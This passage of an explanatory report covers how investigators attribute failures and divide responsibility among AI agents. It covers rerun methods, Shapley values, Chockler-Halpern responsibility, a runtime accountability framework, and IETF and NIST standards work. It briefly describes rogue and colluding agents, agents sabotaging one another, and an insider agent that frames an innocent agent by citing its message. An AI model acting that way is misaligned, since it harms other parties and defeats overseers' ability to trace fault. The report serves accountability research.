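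Repetition is necessary because the model might choose differently the second time for no particular reason. If one rerun of Marta's request succeeds, the engineer doesn't know whether the change helped or the agents were just luckier. Suppose that the file agent misreads the bag size half the time and that the checker misses the mistake 60% of the time. With 20 reruns from each step, the engineer should expect about these results:

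| Rerun from | Wrong answers in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Step 1, planner's request | 6 |
| Step 2, file agent's report | 6 |
| Step 3, calculation | 12 |
| Step 4, planner's second request | 12 |
| Step 5, checker's approval | 12 |
| Step 6, writer's answer | 20 |

The planner did nothing wrong at step 1, yet rerunning from there reduces failures as much as rerunning from step 2, because the file agent also runs again. An early step can look important just because it comes before the real mistake. To avoid this, Shah chooses the latest step from which rerunning still clearly reduces failures. In Marta's log that is step 5, the last point at which the agents could still have prevented the failure.

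This rule chooses the last step at which the failure could have been avoided, while Zhang and colleagues choose the first. Comparing neighbouring rows is more informative than either rule because it shows that both steps mattered. Failures fall from 20 to 12 when the checker gets another chance, and from 12 to 6 when the file agent does.

#### What reruns cost

Rerunning a six-step log 20 times from each step takes 420 steps in all, if every rerun ends at the same step as the original. For a 130-step log, it takes about 170,000. Twenty reruns per step also give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If 12 of the 20 fail, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%.

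Testing only a few suspected errors takes much less computation. Chen and colleagues had a model propose up to three, corrected each one, and watched only the next three steps, because random differences build up as a run continues. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, a modest gain given that the method requires keeping a working copy of every system.

Ma and colleagues went further and tried to repair the failed runs. Their program, DoVer, has a model identify a suspicious step, rewrite the plan or instruction there, and let the agents continue. It turned 18% to 28% of failed Magentic-One runs into successes, and confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of its suspicions. A successful repair is better evidence than an opinion about a log, but it doesn't prove that the original step was at fault. The rewritten instruction may contain a hint that would have helped even if the original step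 was sound, and the run might have succeeded on a second attempt without any change.

Some runs can't safely be repeated. Rerunning a system to find out which agent sent a hotel three hundred reservations could send the hotel three hundred more. Shah leaves tools with real effects out of scope and uses imitation ones. *CausalFlow* (2026), which also replaces a step and reruns the rest, uses a model to predict the outcome where it can't execute the steps. This avoids the danger but relies on the guesswork that reruns are meant to replace.

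#### Restoring the original conditions

A fair rerun has to start from the same conditions as the original, which is hard when a vendor hosts the model. Shah notes that a hosted model may answer the same prompt differently even at the setting meant to remove randomness. The tool is therefore meant to report how often a replay reproduces the original actions, but the paper doesn't give this rate. Shah has tested the method only on small artificial systems where the cause of the failure was known, and there it found the right step.

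The rest of the system can also differ from the original run in ways that are easy to miss. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test system whose tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed program chose every action, so no language model could introduce differences. Hashes showed that the restored copies of each state were identical, and five copies of each behaved alike in all 24 cases. But the copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved state left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. When they saved that too, every copy matched the original.

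An engineer who compared the copies only with one another would have concluded that the replay was accurate. None of the differences changed the final result in this experiment, so it is unclear how often they would lead someone to blame the wrong step. Still, Pakhomov and Nijkamp sensibly propose that anyone who says an earlier event caused an agent to fail should support the claim with a rerun, or with a method validated against reruns. They also want researchers to measure how closely the restored system matches the original, and found no existing method that reports this.

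### Is there one decisive step?

A failed run may not have one right answer, although everything so far assumes that it does. The experts who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. Their instructions also differed from the formal definition. The experts had to choose the agent with the most serious mistake if several agents made mistakes, and to choose someone even if nobody made an obvious mistake. An expert who thinks that failing to check is worse than misreading a number would label Marta's log "step 5", even though the definition gives step 2.

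Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 of the Magentic-One logs and considered the labels of 14 uncertain. Some had more than one problem:

- In nine, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each of which could have its own decisive error.
- In five, the fault lay between two agents. In one log, the agent in charge told the web agent to click on a control that didn't exist. Instead of reporting this, the web agent clicked on something unrelated.
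- In seven, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step.

GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. When the label is doubtful, we can learn little about the model from an answer marked wrong.

Experts disagree even more when they can choose as many steps as they like. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every step that helped cause the failure in each of 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas about how the agents should do the task. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another might accept starting with code.

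The paper is partly right to conclude that earlier tests understated models' ability to attribute failures by accepting only one answer. The models ranked the suspicious steps much better than chance, but producing a reasonable ranking is easier than naming the right step. The experts may also disagree less than the results suggest, since a strict expert marks more steps than a lenient one even if they agree about the worst mistake. Chen and colleagues' annotators had fuller logs and chose a single step, and their initial agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

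Labels for the cause of a failure are much less open to dispute when researchers plant the error themselves. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, whose creators produced 12,326 labels by replaying successful parts of runs and inserting one mistake. But a planted mistake may be easier to notice than a natural one, and runs with one planted error can't show how a method handles several. *POIROT* (2026) tests methods on runs that can contain several faulty agents, and counts an answer as correct only if it names all the faulty agents and no others.

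For natural failures, choosing the earliest decisive error remains a convention. It produces a single answer and usually leads engineers to the source of the problem. But it favours any agent whose job was to catch other agents' mistakes, because that agent's failure always comes later. Suppose one company supplied Marta's file agent and another supplied the checker. The first company is at fault if the cause is defined as the earliest decisive error, but the second is at fault if it is defined as the last opportunity to prevent the failure. In a dispute over money, each company would have reason to prefer the definition that puts the other at fault.

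### What the scores prove about fault

These methods are most useful to an operator that wants to improve its own agents. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that all three of their methods correctly identified the Magentic-One agent that made the most decisive errors overall, even though the methods were often wrong about individual runs. That is enough to decide which agent to repair first. An engineer can also use the output as a list of places to look, and loses little time if the first one is wrong.

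The scores are much weaker support for an accusation. On the long logs, EMFA named the right agent 74% of the time and the right step 33% of the time. Identifying the right step also identifies the right agent, so in about 41% of the logs EMFA named the right agent but the wrong step. In the remaining 26% it named the wrong agent. If a lawyer relied on such a report, the other side's engineers could easily disprove its account of what happened, even where it named the right agent.

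A benchmark score also does not give the probability that a method is right about a particular incident. In these benchmarks, small teams of agents take turns, and nobody has a reason to falsify the log. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face met none of these conditions, and METR could only estimate when each action happened. Finding the earliest decisive step requires knowing the order of the steps, and Who&When scores do not measure how well a method works when that order is unknown.

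A rerun is better evidence if the engineers repeat it enough times and check that they have restored the original conditions. Suppose Marta orders 21,000 kg of flour because of the agents' answer and wants compensation for the 7,560 kg she doesn't need. If reruns almost always give 13,440 kg once the file agent reports the right bag size, she has good evidence that the misreading caused her loss. She would still have to show that the file agent's supplier owed her an accurate reading of the invoices.

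## Dividing responsibility when several agents contributed

Failure attribution usually means finding one decisive error, but some failures don't have one. Suppose a railway's timetable server fails whenever it receives more than 100 requests a second. A ticket agency's agent sends 60 a second, while agents run by a hotel, a museum and a taxi firm send 30 each. The server receives 150 and goes down. All four agents send their requests at the same time, so there is no earliest mistake to correct, and none sends enough to crash the server alone. The railway still wants to know how far each of them was responsible.

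### Three ways to calculate responsibility

Under the traditional but-for test, an agent caused the failure if the failure would not have happened without it. Without the ticket agency's agent, the server would have received 90 requests a second and stayed up. It would still have failed without the hotel's agent, at 120 requests a second, and the same is true for the museum's and the taxi firm's. The test therefore identifies only the ticket agency's agent as a cause, although the other three together sent more than half of the traffic.

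The test can also pick out nobody, as with the three interchangeable booking agents in Ruth's case. If five agents had each sent 30 requests, removing any one would still have left 120, enough to crash the server. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) describes the same problem with three factories whose pollution kills fish, and finds that individual responsibility is especially hard to establish when the factories all decide at once. The NESS test avoids this problem. The ticket agency and any two of the others together send 120 requests, and removing any one of these three would leave too few to crash the server. All four therefore count as causes, but the NESS test doesn't give any of them a larger part than the rest.

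Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure that does. They compare an election won 11–0 with one won 6–5. Each of the eleven voters seems less responsible for the result than each of the six, because no single vote decided the 11–0 election. Their degree of responsibility depends on how many other things would have had to change before a given vote, or agent, became critical:

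```
degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

k = the fewest other changes after which the outcome
    depends on this agent
```

In the 11–0 election, five other people would have had to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In the server example, the ticket agency's agent is already critical, so its *k* is 0 and its degree is 1. The hotel's agent becomes critical if the museum's sends nothing, because the total is then 120 with the hotel and 90 without it. Its *k* is therefore 1 and its degree is 1/2. The museum's and the taxi firm's agents have the same *k* and degree as the hotel's.

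Chockler and Halpern's underlying definition of a cause also takes account of the order of events. In one of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's arrives. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, since Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, but under the definition her throw is a cause and his is not. Similarly, if the server had already crashed when the taxi firm's requests arrived, the taxi firm's degree of responsibility would be 0.

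The third method is the Shapley value. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), it comes from economics, where its purpose was to divide a surplus fairly among producers who had created it together. Imagine that the four agents start one at a time, in a random order, and that whichever one takes the total above 100 gets all the responsibility for that order. An agent's Shapley value is its average over all 24 possible orders. The result depends on when the ticket agency's agent starts:

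| Ticket agency's place in the order | Running total | Who takes it above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60, 90, 120, 150 | One of the other three |
| Second | 30, 90, 120, 150 | One of the other three |
| Third | 30, 60, 120, 150 | The ticket agency |
| Fourth | 30, 60, 90, 150 | The ticket agency |

The ticket agency pushes the total over the threshold in half of the orderings, so its share is 1/2. The other three split the remaining half equally and get 1/6 each.

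| Method | Ticket agency | Hotel | Museum | Taxi firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Yes | No | No | No | – |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

The methods give different results because they measure different things. The but-for test helps an engineer who can block only one agent choose which one to block. The degree of responsibility indicates how close each agent came to being decisive. The degrees add up to 2 1/2, so they can't serve as shares of a bill. The Shapley values always add up to the whole effect, so the railway could use them to divide a £6,000 repair bill into £3,000 for the ticket agency and £1,000 for each of the others. Dividing the bill by traffic would charge the ticket agency only £2,400, because it ignores how much harder it is to reach 100 without the ticket agency.

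A high Shapley score, which measures average contribution, doesn't prove that a component was responsible for a particular incident. *FunnelAudit* (2026) compared Shapley scores with an exact test of responsibility in recommender systems, where several controls together decide which items a user sees. The control with the highest score was responsible in at least 96% of incidents in which an item appeared, but in only 25% to 61% of those in which an item was left out.

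Some philosophers doubt that responsibility can always be divided. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), which uses the Shapley value to apportion a group's blame, cites Cooper's comparison with a stew, whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine rather than from a fixed amount contributed by each. The server case is easier because requests add up. The stew comparison fits better when agents with conflicting instructions start to sabotage one another, since the harm comes from the combination. Investigators could still calculate Shapley values for such a case, but the results would be little help in explaining what went wrong.

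### Uncertain outcomes

The timetable server always fails above 100 requests, but most real systems are less predictable. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) adapts the Shapley value to outcomes that depend partly on chance. For each group of agents, it calculates how likely the harm would be if that group behaved as it did and everyone else did their best to prevent it.

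In one example, two driverless cars approach an icy junction. Car 1 would stop 80% of the time if it braked, and car 2 only 40% of the time. Neither brakes, and they crash.

| Cars that don't brake | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Car 1 only | 0.60 |
| Car 2 only | 0.20 |
| Both | 1 |

There are two possible orders, so each car's responsibility is the average of two differences:

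```
car 1:  ½ × (0.60 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.20) = 0.64
car 2:  ½ × (0.20 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.60) = 0.24
```

The two cars' responsibilities add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that the cars would have crashed even if both had braked, and Mu and Najib assign it to neither car. If both cars had braked and crashed anyway, each would have a responsibility of 0. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (2026) similarly sets aside a share for background risk before dividing responsibility for a cancer between smoking and asbestos.

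The same method can assign part of the responsibility to the server. Suppose a hardware fault gives it a one-in-ten chance of failing that morning even without heavy traffic. The ticket agency's responsibility then falls from 0.50 to 0.45 and each of the others' falls from about 0.17 to 0.15, which leaves 0.10 for the fault.

Car 1's responsibility is more than twice car 2's, although both cars did the same thing, because car 1 had a better chance of stopping. That makes sense if the question is who could have prevented the crash. But it also means that a manufacturer that fits better brakes bears more responsibility whenever its car fails to use them. The assumption that everyone outside the group would cooperate to prevent the harm is also optimistic when the agents belong to strangers who can't see one another's plans.

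Mu and Najib's work is purely theoretical, and they know every probability in their example. After a real failure, engineers would have to estimate the probabilities from reruns, and it is difficult to restore the original conditions for those reruns.

### How people divide responsibility

A formula is unlikely to settle a dispute if most people find its results unfair. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain events, describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. A model based on Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility predicted how people assigned responsibility to individual players better than two simpler models did. One was a simple counterfactual test, much like the but-for test. The other based each player's responsibility on how far their count was from the right answer,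 roughly like basing the four agents' responsibility on how many requests they sent.

This suggests that people hold someone partly responsible even when that person's action wasn't decisive. The comparison didn't include the Shapley value, so it doesn't show that people prefer the degree of responsibility over it.

Tenenbaum, Gerstenberg and colleagues studied how people judge voters, who resemble the four agents because the outcome depends on whether a total passes a threshold. In their model, people combine a person's causal role with what the action suggests about the person's character. An observer might therefore blame the ticket agency partly because sending 60 requests a second looks greedy, a factor that none of the three formulas includes.

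### Tracing responsibility while agents are running

These calculations all begin after the harm, but *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) describes a framework that assigns responsibility while a multi-agent system (MAS) is still running, so that a supervisor can intervene. The framework looks for harmful emergent norms, which are lasting patterns of behaviour that break a rule even though nobody designed any agent to break it. For example, agents that share a server might each learn to request more than they need because the others do.

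The framework has four stages:

1. It records the agents' actions and messages in a tamper-evident log.
2. It tests whether earlier events help to predict later ones, and links those that do.
3. A detector follows a measure such as how unequally the agents share a resource. It adds up how far the measure drifts above its normal level, and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold.
4. The supervisor finds the agents most responsible for the events behind the alarm and reduces their rewards. If they continue, it installs a patch that blocks the forbidden actions. It can also slow down communication between agents that seem to be colluding.

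Alqithami defines responsibility with a formula like the Shapley value, but the framework calculates a simpler score. It traces every path of links from an agent's actions to the event and gives each path a weight of 0.8 to the power of its length. It then divides the agent's total weight by the total for all agents. If one link connects the hotel's agent to a failure and a chain of three connects the museum's, the weights are 0.8 and 0.512, and the shares are 61% and 39%. This score is quick to calculate, but it doesn't account for what would have happened without either agent. Two events may also appear linked only because a third caused both.

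#### The guarantee

Alqithami's main theorem is meant to limit how often agents break the rule in the long run:

```
share of steps that break the rule ≤ αH / (λH − g)

α = rate of false alarms
H = number of steps that a penalty lasts
λ = penalty per step for a fully responsible agent
g = the most that a rogue agent can gain per step
```

With a false-alarm rate of 0.05, penalties that last 25 steps, a maximum gain of 1 and a penalty of 0.2, the limit is 1.25/4, or 31%.

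The guarantee is weaker than it appears, because the theorem requires only that λH be greater than g. A penalty of 0.06 satisfies this, since 0.06 × 25 = 1.5, but the formula then gives a limit of 250%, which rules nothing out. The proof outline also assumes that 25 steps of penalties outweigh 25 steps of gains, which would require a penalty greater than 1. With a penalty of 1.1, the limit would be about 5%, so the theorem may be useful when penalties are large, but the stated condition doesn't ensure that they are.

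#### The simulations

Alqithami tested the framework on two simple games. In one, agents repeatedly request shares of a limited resource, and very large requests break the rules. In the other, agents contribute to a common fund, and very small contributions break the rules. Groups of 10, 50 or 100 agents learned to play by trial and error, and in some runs up to 10% of them misbehaved on purpose. The main experiment had 87,480 runs across 324 combinations of settings.

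The framework reduced rule-breaking in 96% of the combinations, but the median reduction was only 11.9%. The agents' total reward hardly changed. In a separate test with 500 agents and no deliberate misbehaviour, the reduction was 1.5%.

To find out which parts of the framework mattered, Alqithami removed some of them. These are the results for ten agents in the resource game:

| Version | Rate of rule-breaking |
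|---|---|
| No framework | 52.0% |
| Penalties only | 52.0% |
| Framework without attribution | 52.0% |
| Patches only | 41.1% |
| Full framework | 41.1% |
| Fixed limit on every agent's actions | 0% |

Although the theorem is about penalties, penalties alone achieved nothing, and the whole improvement came from the patches. Attribution seems to have helped, probably because the supervisor needs it to decide which agents to patch. But a fixed limit on every agent prevented all violations and gave a slightly higher total reward. A railway that knows its server fails above 100 requests would do better to limit each agent's requests in advance than to work out afterwards which agents were responsible. A fixed limit is harder to set when nobody knows beforehand which actions will be harmful.

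The framework was better at identifying misbehaving agents than at stopping them. When 10% of the agents misbehaved deliberately, it ranked one of them as most responsible in 97% of the cases it scored. The median delay before an alarm was 71 steps.

These results probably have little bearing on agents that companies have deployed. The simulated agents played games with one measurable rule, and the researcher knew which agents were rogue. A language-model agent can do harm in many ways that no one thought to measure. The simulations also used an ordinary event log, without the cryptographic signatures specified in the design. Most importantly, the intervention that worked requires control over the agents. The railway can't install a patch in the hotel's agent, so the framework suits an operator that runs the whole collective.

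### How the shares can change

#### The choice of baseline

To say what difference an agent made, an investigator has to compare what it did with something else it could have done. The server example assumed that the alternative was to send nothing. Suppose instead that the railway allows each agent a certain number of requests a second, and the investigator asks what would have happened if the agents had kept to that allowance. The Shapley values change a great deal:

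| What each agent should have sent | Ticket agency | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 20 requests | 3/4 | 1/12 |
| 25 requests | 1/4 | 1/4 |

With an allowance of 20, the ticket agency's extra 40 requests would crash the server even if the other three agents stayed within their allowances. Those three could crash it without the ticket agency only if they all exceeded their allowances. With an allowance of 25, the permitted traffic already adds up to 100, so any excess would crash the server, and all four agents get equal shares of responsibility.

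The traffic is the same in every row, so the investigator's choice of baseline could by itself decide a large part of an operator's case. A limit that the railway published in advance would be much easier to defend than one chosen after the crash. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) warns against comparing its Shapley-based values across different models, so a share of 1/2 in one incident doesn't necessarily mean the same as 1/2 in another.

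#### Splitting one agent into several

The ticket agency could reduce its share of responsibility without sending less traffic. If it replaced its agent with two that sent 30 requests each, there would be five identical agents, each with a Shapley value of 1/5. The agency's combined share would fall from 1/2 to 2/5, and each other operator's share would rise from 1/6 to 1/5, although those operators had changed nothing. The but-for test would no longer identify any of the agency's agents as a cause, because no single agent would be decisive. Each of the agency's two agents would have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, compared with 1 for the original agent.

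The remedy is to add up each operator's traffic before dividing responsibility. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, take a similar approach in a system that applies Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility to signed records of agents' messages. They prove that a participant can't change its degree by splitting its output into more messages. But the proof covers only messages with the same author, so an operator could still register two agents as if they belonged to different people. Component attribution then depends on operator attribution, because nobody can combine the agents' shares without knowing who runs them.

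#### The number of agents

Each added agent doubles the number of scenarios needed for an exact calculation. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) notes that Shapley values for *k* agents require 2^*k* counterfactual scenarios. That means 16 for the four agents in the server example and about a million for 20 agents. For the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face, the number has about 211 digits.

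Investigators can instead estimate the values from a random sample of orders. A sample of 1,000 would usually give the ticket agency's share to within about three percentage points. Sampling is easy for the server, where each scenario only requires adding up some numbers, but a scenario with language-model agents may require many reruns. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility can also be hard to compute. Du and Chen point out that even deciding whether something was a cause is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

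Sometimes the evidence won't support any of these calculations. *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026), which divides responsibility among an agent's decisions in order to train it, argues that one can't tell from a record of a single run how much each decision contributed. Its method assigns equal shares instead, but reserves half of the responsibility if there may be sources the record doesn't identify. If the railway knew only that four agents had been connected and suspected that there were more, each of the four would get 1/8, and the other half would be reserved for agents the railway couldn't identify.

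### Why a causal share is not blame

Suppose the ticket agency had paid for 60 requests a second, while the other three had agreed to send no more than 10. The ticket agency would still have the largest share on all three measures, but it would be the only one of the four that had kept its agreement. In the psychological theories that *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) draws on, a good excuse can also reduce a person's blame even if they remain responsible.

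Blame also depends on what someone knew. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected before acting. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

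In the server example, suppose the hotel reasonably believed there was a 90% chance that the other agents would send 40 requests in total and a 10% chance that they would send 120. The hotel's 30 requests would do no harm in the first case, and the hotel would have a degree of responsibility of 1/2 in the second. Its degree of blame is therefore 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05, a tenth of its degree of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern suggest that a court may care more about what the hotel should have known than about what it did know. They also deliberately leave out intentions, so the measure wouldn't distinguish a careless operator from one that wanted the server to crash.

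No formula can remove this difficulty entirely. It is reasonable to require that an agent's contribution be the same in situations the agent can't tell apart. *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (2021) proves that any measure meeting this requirement must either leave nobody responsible for some outcomes or hold some agents responsible whatever they do. This problem arises for the hotel's agent because it can't see how much traffic the others are sending.

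A malicious agent can also make an innocent one look like the cause. Du and Chen describe an insider that behaves well unless it sees a message from its chosen victim. It then issues a harmful command that cites the message. Without the victim's message the harm would not have occurred, so the but-for test counts the victim as a cause, with a degree of responsibility of 1. To protect victims, their system reports four separate findings: which duties a participant had, whether it broke them, whether the breach made a difference, and how much harm resulted. The system finds a participant culpable only if the participant broke a duty and the breach made a difference.

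In tests with language models that worked together on school mathematics problems, Du and Chen's system cut a standard AI judge's error in assigning responsibility to about a third. On incidents modelled on public records of robot accidents, it correctly recovered the responsibility that Du and Chen had built in. It blamed nobody when the incident was a genuine accident, whereas the AI judges always named someone. But its guarantees hold only if agents influence one another solely through the recorded channel and nobody steals a signing key. The agents in the July 2026 intrusion communicated through a package server that wasn't meant for that. The system also works only if somebody has written down each agent's duties beforehand, so the railway can't show that the hotel broke a limit that nobody set.

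## Standards bodies and legal duties

Ruth could trace her ticket to Oslo only if the assistant's maker, the booking agency and the airline all recorded the same things in compatible formats. Standards bodies can agree on the formats, but companies may ignore a standard, and an airline may not keep a record that could cost it money unless a law requires it. By December 2026 several of the components had published standards, while the main proposal for combining them was still at an early stage. Legislators had written the existing AI logging rules mostly with single systems in mind.

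### From draft to standard

Much of the relevant work happens at the IETF, where anyone can publish a proposal, called an Internet-Draft. A draft initially represents only its authors and lapses after six months unless they renew it. A working group may then adopt the draft and take over its text. A finished document becomes an RFC, though only some RFCs are standards. Flanagan warns that a group may discuss a proposal without accepting it. Partly because of agents, the OAuth group scheduled online meetings for September and October 2026 on whether its long-standing assumptions still hold. The proposals it discussed were at very different stages.

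People who want a new working group usually first request a "birds of a feather" (BoF) session, where engineers debate whether the problem is worth solving and whether the IETF should solve it. The IETF's steering group then decides whether to approve the new group's charter.

### The AUDIT proposal

The IETF proposal closest to the subject is AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability). It grew out of Kühlewind and Birkholz's audit architecture, whose first version, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), gives regulatory requirements and users' trust as the reasons for the work. In late May, Kühlewind requested a birds-of-a-feather (BoF) session at the July meeting, aimed at forming a working group (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026).

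The charter that Kühlewind and Birkholz proposed would have the group write four kinds of document:

- an architecture that explains who records what
- data models for the records, covering agents' identities, delegation and changes in permissions
- extensions to existing protocols, such as HTTP and OAuth, to carry the audit context
- advice on running the system securely and protecting privacy.

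Only the data models and the protocol extensions would be standards. Kühlewind lists the data model as the only entirely new piece, since the rest would extend or adapt existing technology. The charter rules out writing auditing policies or compliance frameworks. An AUDIT standard could therefore define how the airline records Ruth's price limit, but it would not require the airline to record it.

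When Kühlewind and Birkholz circulated the charter, the engineer Thomas Fossati warned that it overlapped heavily with the work of at least four existing groups: OAuth, WIMSE, SCITT and RATS. Brooks (2026), in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, asked how the agents would prove their identities. Kühlewind replied that AUDIT would rely on other groups for that, and she added a sentence to the charter saying so. Brooks agreed and then recommended his own identifier scheme.

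The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, and the request's document history lists no reason. Overlap with other groups is a plausible reason. However, the document history of *Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026) shows that in June the IETF approved a request for a session on agent communication, a subject that also overlaps with other groups.

AUDIT got its session four months later, at IETF 127 in San Francisco. The agenda set aside 90 minutes, a third of it for open discussion of the scope and charter, and barred presentations of particular solutions. Speakers were to present cases involving ordinary users, companies' cloud accounts, and audio and text conversations. The session was to end with questions to the attendees and remarks from the area director, the IETF official who oversees the subject.

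Flanagan, who attended the meeting, reports no decision on AUDIT in her account of 1 December. Even a favourable show of hands would not have created a working group, because the steering group would still have had to approve the charter. AUDIT is therefore best described as an individual proposal with a draft charter and some organised support.

### The vote on agent communication

The July meeting in Vienna offers a better view of what IETF engineers think, because the chairs of the agent communication session put eight questions to the room. The proposed group, agentproto, would define how agents maintain a shared session across companies and kinds of media. These are some of the results, from the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026):

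| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

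About three quarters of those who took a side wanted the group, but a similar share thought its scope was wrong. Some may have meant that the scope was incomplete, since Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the proponents, pointed out that a correct scope is not the same as a complete one. The last two rows, which may matter more in the long run, show that more than three times as many people offered to write or review documents as offered to implement them.

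The results don't bind the IETF. The minutes are still a draft, so speakers may correct them. One of the chairs compiled them with Claude from human notes, the chat and the slides. The chairs sent the dispute over scope to a mailing list. In November the AUDIT agenda listed agentproto as related work.

Several people in Vienna raised the tracing problem. Naveed Ihsanullah argued that an audit is worth building only if it can identify who was responsible for an agent. The proposal left identity to WIMSE and OAuth, but their credentials expire, and an investigator may need to know who owned an agent long after its session ended. Thomas Hardjono asked whether the group would provide a way to designate an agent's owner for legal liability, and said the American Bar Association was interested. Altanai Bisht objected to the charter excluding agents' behaviour entirely, arguing that the protocol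 could at least carry signals that help applications detect misuse.

Accountability was still not a settled part of the group's work. According to the IETF slides for the session, authorisation belonged to the OAuth group, workload identity to WIMSE, and the A2A and MCP protocols to the Linux Foundation, and agentproto could coordinate with the others but not direct them. This division prevents duplicate work, but it can also leave no group responsible for a need such as Ihsanullah's durable owner.

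The same difficulty had come up two days earlier, in a session on DAWN, a proposed group on how agents find one another. According to the IETF (2026) minutes, Ihsanullah asked the group to state which identity and accountability features it needed, and who would supply them, before designing a protocol. Steven Mih wanted a verifiable record of agents' actions that would also work for agents with no web domain. At the end, the area director, Éric Vyncke, was unsure whether the IETF would charter anything, though he was more hopeful than before.

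### Competing identity proposals

Work on agents' identities has gone further. The WIMSE group has adopted an architecture for identifying running software, which reached version 07 in March 2026 (*Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*). It has also adopted AIMS, a document specifically about AI agents (Flanagan, 2026, *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*). IDPro's *Assembly Required*, written when AIMS was still a personal draft in its fourth version, explains that AIMS's authors began it because new proposals kept reinventing what OAuth, SPIFFE and WIMSE already did. They argue that the field has an "assembly gap" rather than a standards gap.

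Flanagan wrote that article partly because two independent proposals for authorising agents were both named AAuth. Dick Hardt's version has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. The other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. An investigator who read "AAuth" in a company's log would have to find out which proposal it referred to.

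Other parts of the field also have many proposals. Ni and Liu (2026), in *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, proposed another way to give agents their own identities and credentials through WIMSE. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) addresses the need to trust that a token's issuer narrowed the authority at each handoff. Sato (2026), in *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems*, proposed a separate format for audit records a few days after AUDIT appeared. The format is meant to let operators prove to a regulator that an agent stayed under control, and it depends on two of Sato's other drafts.

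Some of the competing proposals overlap less than they seem to. Flanagan separates what an agent is trying to do, who it is, what evidence supports a decision about it, and who makes that decision. Two proposals for "agent authorisation" may address different items on that list. The IETF has also tried to coordinate the proposals. In March 2026 it held a session, described in Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*, to survey work on agents at the IETF and elsewhere and to decide what the IETF should pursue. Many drafts still appeared two months later, which suggests that a survey alone isn't enough to get people to combine their work.

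The IESG's *WG Action* (2025) announced in October that the IETF had formed Web Bot Auth, a group developing ways for automated visitors to prove to websites who sent them. This could help a hotel identify the company behind a burst of automated bookings, but it would not show which of the company's agents went wrong.

### Work outside the IETF

NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and Srinivasan notes that it made agents' identity a research priority. NIST's posts since then, including the design tenets that Booth and three colleagues published in October, are non-binding advice. NIST has also published a playbook for agents that go rogue. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) criticises the playbook for leaving victims dangerously exposed. After the July 2026 intrusion began, for example, Hugging Face needed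 a way to find out whose agents were involved.

The W3C has published Trace Context and PROV as standards, but it designed neither for AI agents. Its newer work on agents takes place in community groups, which anyone can join and whose reports are not W3C standards. According to Srinivasan, one of these groups is working on how agents identify and find one another. At a meeting in April 2026, another, the Credentials Community Group, heard a presentation on a proposed identity standard for MCP and banned bots from its mailing list, as recorded in W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026).

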